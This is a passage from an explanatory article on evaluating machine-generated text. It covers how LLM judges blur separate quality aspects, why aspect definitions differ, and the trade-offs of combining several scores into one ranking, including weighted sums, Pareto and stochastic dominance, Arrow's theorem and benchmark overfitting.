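| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
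|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 18.3 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| Told to ignore other aspects | 18.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| All aspects in one reply | 18.9 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| DimCheck | 16.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

The instruction made almost no difference. On SummEval, it slightly increased the gap with all three models.

DimCheck edits the judge's written analysis. The judge first analyses the text and scores it on the target aspect. A language model then goes through the other aspects one at a time and deletes any remark that concerns that aspect but not the target. Finally, the judge scores the text again using the edited analysis. In one example, the judge's analysis of relevance listed four criticisms: missing details, repetition, a factual error and poor organisation. DimCheck deleted the last two, and the new score was 3, the same as the human score.

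DimCheck reduced the average gap by about two points, and the judges' overall agreement with people hardly changed. All four SummEval gaps remained significant. On the SummEval summaries, DimCheck edited 46% to 84% of the analyses, depending on the model, but only 9% to 14% of the scores changed. When Terentowicz and colleagues edited judges' lists of errors, the scores also often stayed the same. The text being scored is still in the prompt, so its other aspects can influence the score even when the analysis no longer mentions them.

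The editing is also slow. With Llama 3.3 70B on four graphics processors, scoring the SummEval summaries took about 20 minutes and editing the analyses took another two hours. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the job took about 20 minutes on one processor, and its results were almost as good.

Checklists don't solve the problem either. CheckEval had smaller gaps than the ordinary judge on summaries (25.3 against 30.0 with Llama) but larger ones on conversations (18.3 against 13.1). FActScore had much smaller gaps than any of these methods, which suggests that a procedure designed for one aspect separates it better than instructing a general judge does. But coherence and fluency have no comparable list of facts to check.

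### One name, several meanings

Part of the overlap comes from the definitions. SummEval's raters had to take marks off relevance for redundant information, so a sentence that appears twice can lower both relevance and coherence. OmniScore's definitions overlap more. They require informative text to be correct, plausible text to be consistent with the input, and faithful text not to distort the source, so candidate A's wrong figure could lower three of its four scores.

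Researchers also use the same name for different aspects.

| Name | One definition | Another definition |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Fabbri and colleagues: the whole summary is well organised | Koto and colleagues: neighbouring sentences fit together |
| Faithfulness | Koto and colleagues: the facts agree with the source | Alam and colleagues: the text also omits nothing crucial |
| Fluency | Fabbri and colleagues: includes correct capitalisation | Li and Chaturvedi: the judge should ignore capitalisation |

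Candidate C, which leaves out the size of the fine, is faithful by the first definition but arguably not by the second. Small changes in wording can matter too. SummEval required a summary to include "only" the important information, whereas the prompt in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) requires "all and only" the important aspects. "The court fined Acme" satisfies the first wording, taken literally, but not the second.

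These differences can make a judge look worse than it is. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) points out that G-Eval's fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3 and different criteria from SummEval's, whose raters had used a scale from 1 to 5. When ChatGPT wrote an analysis before scoring, this mismatch significantly lowered its correlation with the human ratings, probably because ChatGPT closely followed instructions that differed from the raters'.

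QCET, a 2024 classification of quality criteria, is an attempt to give each criterion one fixed meaning. Its 111 basic criteria differ partly in whether the evaluator judges the text on its own or compares it with the input, a target text or something outside the task. This separates factual consistency from factual correctness, for example. If the article about Acme had also reported the fine as 9 million euros, candidate A would be consistent with its source but incorrect.

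Yang and colleagues used a language model to sort the criteria named in the papers they surveyed into QCET's categories. They had to add six criteria to the existing 111 to cover what researchers measure. Two annotators checked 155 of the classifications and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. But they gave the model only each criterion's name, without the paper's definition, so it would have put both kinds of "coherence" in the table above into the same category. A classification can fix this problem only if researchers use its definitions when they write their instructions to raters.

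Another approach is to let readers' ratings determine the aspects. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which hundreds of German speakers rated machine-written summaries and translations on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "simple" and "complicated". The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group the pairs whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. After they removed redundant or unclear pairs, eight pairs in four groups remained for each task.

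For summaries, the ratings for precise, complete, coherent and logical formed one group, which explained 54% of the variation. The other three groups explained between 3% and 14% each. For translations, the largest group explained 53%. Readers therefore seem to have one dominant impression of a text and a few weaker ones. Completeness and coherence belong to different aspects in SummEval, but these readers hardly distinguished them, much like the two versions of UniEval. The readers were told to disregard content as far as possible, which may have made completeness harder to judge on its own.

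### Overall quality and finer criteria

If an LLM judge's scores for each aspect of a text partly reflect how it rates the text overall, its scores should match human ratings more closely for overall quality than for particular aspects. Yang and colleagues found this pattern across 70 papers that compared LLM judges with human raters. The median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, and correlations varied widely between papers. The judges' scores also poorly predicted how useful people found a text for a task.

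Dependence between aspects is only one possible cause. People often disagree with each other about coherence, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. Modern systems rarely write ungrammatical sentences, and most of the SummEval systems averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 for fluency. This narrow range of scores probably lowers the correlation for fluency. The papers also differed in their judges, prompts and definitions, so the medians don't show how much each cause contributed.

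A judge that agrees well with people on overall quality may still be unreliable on fluency or coherence. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to test a judge on each aspect they report, using existing human ratings or a sample they annotate themselves, and to rely on human experts where agreement is poor. A test on ordinary texts can still miss the dependence that CorrGap measures, so the sample should include texts that are good on one aspect and bad on another.

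## Turning several scores into a decision

Someone who has a reliable score for every aspect still has to choose a system. Suppose a company has scored three summarisers from 0 to 100 for accuracy, fluency and coverage.

| System | Accuracy | Fluency | Coverage | Average, equal weights | Average, accuracy doubled | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 80 | 60 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 60 |
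| Y | 70 | 95 | 90 | 85.0 | 81.3 | 70 |
| Z | 80 | 75 | 75 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 75 |

X is accurate but leaves a lot out, Y is fluent and thorough but makes more mistakes, and Z is moderately good at everything. Each of the last three columns has a different winner.

### Weights, minimums and pass marks

With a weighted sum, Y wins if accuracy, fluency and coverage count equally, and X wins if accuracy counts double. If fluency and coverage share the remaining weight equally, X overtakes Y when accuracy has about 47% of the total weight. Any total score sets how much of one aspect makes up for a loss in another, but with a weighted sum the company can see that trade-off.

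No set of weights gives Z the highest total. Using X for 45% of documents and Y for the rest would give average scores of 81.25, 88.25 and 76.5, all higher than Z's, so X or Y always has a higher total than Z. A weighted sum therefore won't choose Z, even for a company that wants a system with no serious weakness.

Ranking systems by their lowest score puts Z first. This makes sense if one bad quality can ruin a text, but it ignores all of a system's other scores. It also treats 75 for accuracy as equal to 75 for fluency. Most SummEval systems had nearly full marks for fluency, so fluency would almost never be their lowest score and would rarely affect the ranking.

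Pass marks set a separate minimum for each aspect. If the company requires 75 for accuracy and 70 for the other two, only Z passes. If it lowers the accuracy mark to 70, Y also passes, and the company needs another rule to choose between Y and Z. If it instead raises the coverage mark to 80, nothing passes. Pass marks are probably easier to justify than weights, because it is easier for a hospital to say how many errors it will tolerate than how many points of fluency are worth one point of accuracy. However, a tiny difference near a mark can decide the outcome, while X gets no credit for exceeding the accuracy mark by 20 points.

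### Pareto dominance

One system Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. A fourth summariser with scores of 78, 70 and 70 would be worse than Z on all three aspects, so the company could reject it without discussing weights. The systems that no other system dominates make up the Pareto front. X, Y and Z are all on it because each beats each of the others on at least one aspect, so dominance alone can't rank them.

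Dominance becomes rarer as aspects are added. If *d* aspects are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other is

2 × (1/2)ᵈ

If two systems were equally likely to win on each aspect, independently of the others, the chance that one would beat the other on every aspect would be 25% for three aspects and 0.2% for ten. Real aspects are usually related, which makes such dominance more common, but the best systems often trade one quality for another.

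*Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2024) compared 354 ways of continuing a passage, using six models with 59 settings each. It scored them on coherence with the prompt, diversity of wording, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Only a very small percentage of the 124,962 comparisons, which count each pair in both directions, showed clear dominance. In most, the metrics contradicted each other or showed no difference.

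The researchers then tried three ways of ranking the methods on prompts from Wikipedia articles.

- A Bradley-Terry model gives each method a "worth" based on how often it dominates others on individual prompts. A method with twice the worth of another should win against it twice as often as it loses. This ranked a version of Mistral 7B first.
- Q\*Text is a weighted average of the three metrics that penalises extreme values, with weights and penalties fitted to human ratings. It ranked a version of Falcon 2 first.
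- Union-free generic depth looks for the ordering most typical of the individual prompts and allows methods to remain unranked. The researchers applied it to four methods with high Bradley-Terry worths, all versions of Mistral 7B, and the most typical result was no order at all.

Combining the same three metrics in three ways therefore produced two different winners and, in one case, no winner. Garces Arias and colleagues recommend Q\*Text if users need to know how much better one method is, the Bradley-Terry model if they need only a complete ranking, and the depth method if they can accept an incomplete one. They object to weighted sums because the weights are arbitrary. Q\*Text also uses weights, but they are less arbitrary because they are fitted to ratings. It can still miss serious faults, since none of its three components checks facts. For one prompt, it scored a continuation by GPT2-XL,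 a small model from 2019, almost as high as the human text (86.69 versus 87.33).

### Letting the metrics vote

Another way to avoid weights is to treat each metric as a voter that ranks the systems. Y beats X on two of the three aspects and also beats Z on two, so Y wins by majority. But majorities don't always produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM MMLU, a set of exam-style tests of language models. On questions about formal logic, three metrics ranked three models as follows.

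| Rank | Accuracy | Speed | Short output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote across the metrics produces a cycle with no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

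Averaging each system's ranks avoids cycles, but adding more systems can reverse the order of two existing ones. Summariser X ranks first, second and third on the three aspects, for an average of 2, while Y ranks third, first and first, for an average of 1.67. If we add two systems with scores of 78, 70 and 55 and of 76, 65 and 50, X is better than both on every aspect, so nobody would choose either. But both are more accurate than Y, which drops to fifth for accuracy and to an average rank of 2.33. X still averages 2 and now leads, although neither X nor Y has changed. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

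Both problems are examples of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more systems, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- it produces a consistent overall ranking from any possible set of rankings
- if every metric prefers one system to another, so does the overall ranking
- the order of two systems depends only on how the metrics order those two
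- no single metric always decides the result

The theorem has limited force here because real metrics don't produce every possible set of rankings. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the systems can be lined up, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric's scores peak at one point on the line and fall in either direction from it. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, or about 41%. The theorem also doesn't apply to a weighted sum, which uses the sizes of the gaps between scores and not just their order, but someone has to choose the weights.

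### Comparing systems without fixing the weights

Few researchers apply any explicit rule. For *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), Garces Arias and colleagues surveyed preprints on text generation. The share that evaluated several metrics individually rose from 83.9% in 2022 to 88.0% in 2024, while the share that compared systems on several criteria jointly fell from 10.2% to 7.6%. They don't state how many papers they examined, and with 300 a year, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance. The 88.0% is more informative than the trend because it means that most authors already publish several scores and leave readers to combine them. Oliva and colleagues add that authors often do so without enough thought about what each metric means, and advise choosing complementary metrics that suit the task.

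The main part of the 2025 study presents a method that compares systems without choosing weights. It also respects the difference between two kinds of score. Differences between automatic scores may be meaningful, so that a gain of 10 points is twice a gain of 5. Human marks from 1 to 5 may show only an order, because the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. The method, called generalised stochastic dominance, works like this:

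1. One text counts as at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every score.
2. The size of an improvement counts only where the scores justify it. An improvement is at least as large as another if it gains at least as much on the automatic scores and covers at least the same range of human marks.
3. The researchers consider every utility function, meaning every way of turning a text's scores into one number, that is consistent with these two comparisons.
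4. System S dominates system S′ if its average utility is at least as high under all of these functions.

In symbols,

D(S, S′) = lowest value, over all allowed functions u, of (average u for S − average u for S′)

and S dominates S′ if D(S, S′) is zero or more.

Suppose the two texts from S score 5 and 2, and the two from S′ both score 3. If the scores show only an order, we can't say whether S or S′ is better, because avoiding a 2 may matter more to someone than getting a 5. If the steps between scores are equal, S is better overall, because it gains two points on one text and loses only one on the other.

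The systems that no other system strictly dominates form the front. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced this front for comparing classifiers, as an alternative that uses the available information better than the Pareto front does. If differences in all three of the company's scores were meaningful, X, Y and Z would still all be on the front, because each has a lower average than each rival on some aspect, and the allowed functions include one that counts only that aspect.

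#### The test on decoding strategies

Garces Arias and colleagues applied the method to decoding strategies, the procedures that choose each next token from a model's probabilities. They had Qwen 2.5 7B continue 50 passages from Wikipedia and Wikinews with each of five strategies, and included the original human continuations as a sixth competitor. Two of the researchers rated all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from, and the third score was Q\*Text. These were the averages.

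| Source of the text | Q\*Text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Top-*p* sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Top-*k* sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

They then tested whether human text belonged on the front. The null hypothesis was that at least one strategy dominated it. They compared human text with each strategy using an adapted permutation test. A permutation test shuffles the labels on the texts many times, recalculates the statistic (here based on D) and checks whether the real value is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones. All five comparisons were significant at the 5% level, so they concluded that human text was on the front. This conclusion assumes that the passages were a fair sample, and they calculated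 that it would hold if one of the 50 came from another population, but not if two did.

The result is modest, because being on the front means only that no strategy dominates human text, which need not be the best. Human text had the highest average on every score, so no strategy could have dominated it in this sample. The test shows only that this is unlikely to be due to chance.

The averages also show a case the method can't decide. Both raters preferred top-*p* to top-*k* and top-*k* to temperature sampling, while Q\*Text ranked the three in the opposite order. Each strategy therefore has a lower average than each of the others on at least one score, so none can dominate another. The study didn't test these strategies against one another, but anyone choosing among them would have to decide whether to trust the raters or Q\*Text. The method also still depends partly on weights, because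 Q\*Text is itself a weighted total.

### The best case for a total

Weights are easier to defend when the scores being combined are imperfect measures of the same thing. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, looked for the combination of metrics that best predicted expert ratings. Writing *h* for the human score of a text, *sⱼ* for its score on metric *j* and *wⱼ* for that metric's weight, they chose the weights that minimised

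Σ (h − Σⱼ wⱼ × sⱼ)² + λ × Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The sum on the left adds up the squared prediction errors over all the texts. The other term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. The researchers set λ so that three metrics remained. To simulate scoring a new system, they left out each system in turn, fitted the weights to the rest and predicted the missing system's scores. These are the correlations with the experts' ratings of individual texts.

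| Task | Best single metric | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translation | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| English-to-German translation | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Image captions | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| News summaries | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The combination helped clearly on one task and slightly on another. For Chinese to English, it contained COMET, COMET-QE and BLEURT (a learned metric that compares a candidate with a reference). Removing either COMET or BLEURT left the correlation at 0.61, but removing COMET-QE lowered it to 0.57. Of the three, only COMET-QE works without a reference, so the gain seems to have come from adding a different kind of information.

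The combination did poorly on summaries mostly because of one unusual system, a version of GPT-2 that had not been trained on the usual news summaries. Without that system, the combination beat the best single metric on summaries too. This explanation is reasonable, but new systems are often unlike the ones used to fit the weights, so the same problem could recur.

Kasai and colleagues could judge which weights were best by checking them against human ratings, but those ratings were themselves combined scores. The translation experts' scores came from MQM's summed penalties, and the summary scores were averages over SummEval's four aspects. Fitting can find the weights that best reproduce those ratings, but it can't determine whether a reader should care more about accuracy than fluency. The company choosing among X, Y and Z has to decide that for itself.

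### Publishing a total or a profile

A total lets readers compare two systems at a glance, but they can easily mistake a small lead for general superiority. A profile of separate scores is more informative but takes more work to produce and read.

A profile also gives authors more chances to find an apparent improvement. If a new system is exactly as good as the old one on ten unrelated aspects, and the authors test each for an improvement at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They can then highlight that aspect in the abstract. Even with accurate results, the makers of X, Y and Z could each favor their own system by presenting accuracy, fluency or balance as the most important quality. Authors can prevent both problems by naming their main aspect and their rule for combining scores before they see the results.

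Publishing profiles can also let submitters overfit a test set faster. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated an attacker who submitted thousands of systems to a public ranking. Each system randomly sent every question to one of two language models. One version of the ranking revealed only new records for the total score, while the other revealed the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one dominated. The attacker used this feedback to build a final system by majority vote.

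| Benchmark | False winners, total only | False winners, profiles |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100% |

A false winner is a final system that ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions held back from the ranking. When submissions are ranked by a single total, most fail to set a record and so reveal nothing about the hidden questions. Many more submissions are the best under some set of weights when there are several scores, and each one that appears reveals a little information about those questions. Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of questions needed for trustworthy results can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

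These were deliberate attacks on benchmarks that combine several tasks, and the researchers leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The risk is small for a company that scores three summarisers once, but greater for a public ranking that accepts submissions for years. Its organisers could publish full profiles more safely if they replaced the test texts regularly.
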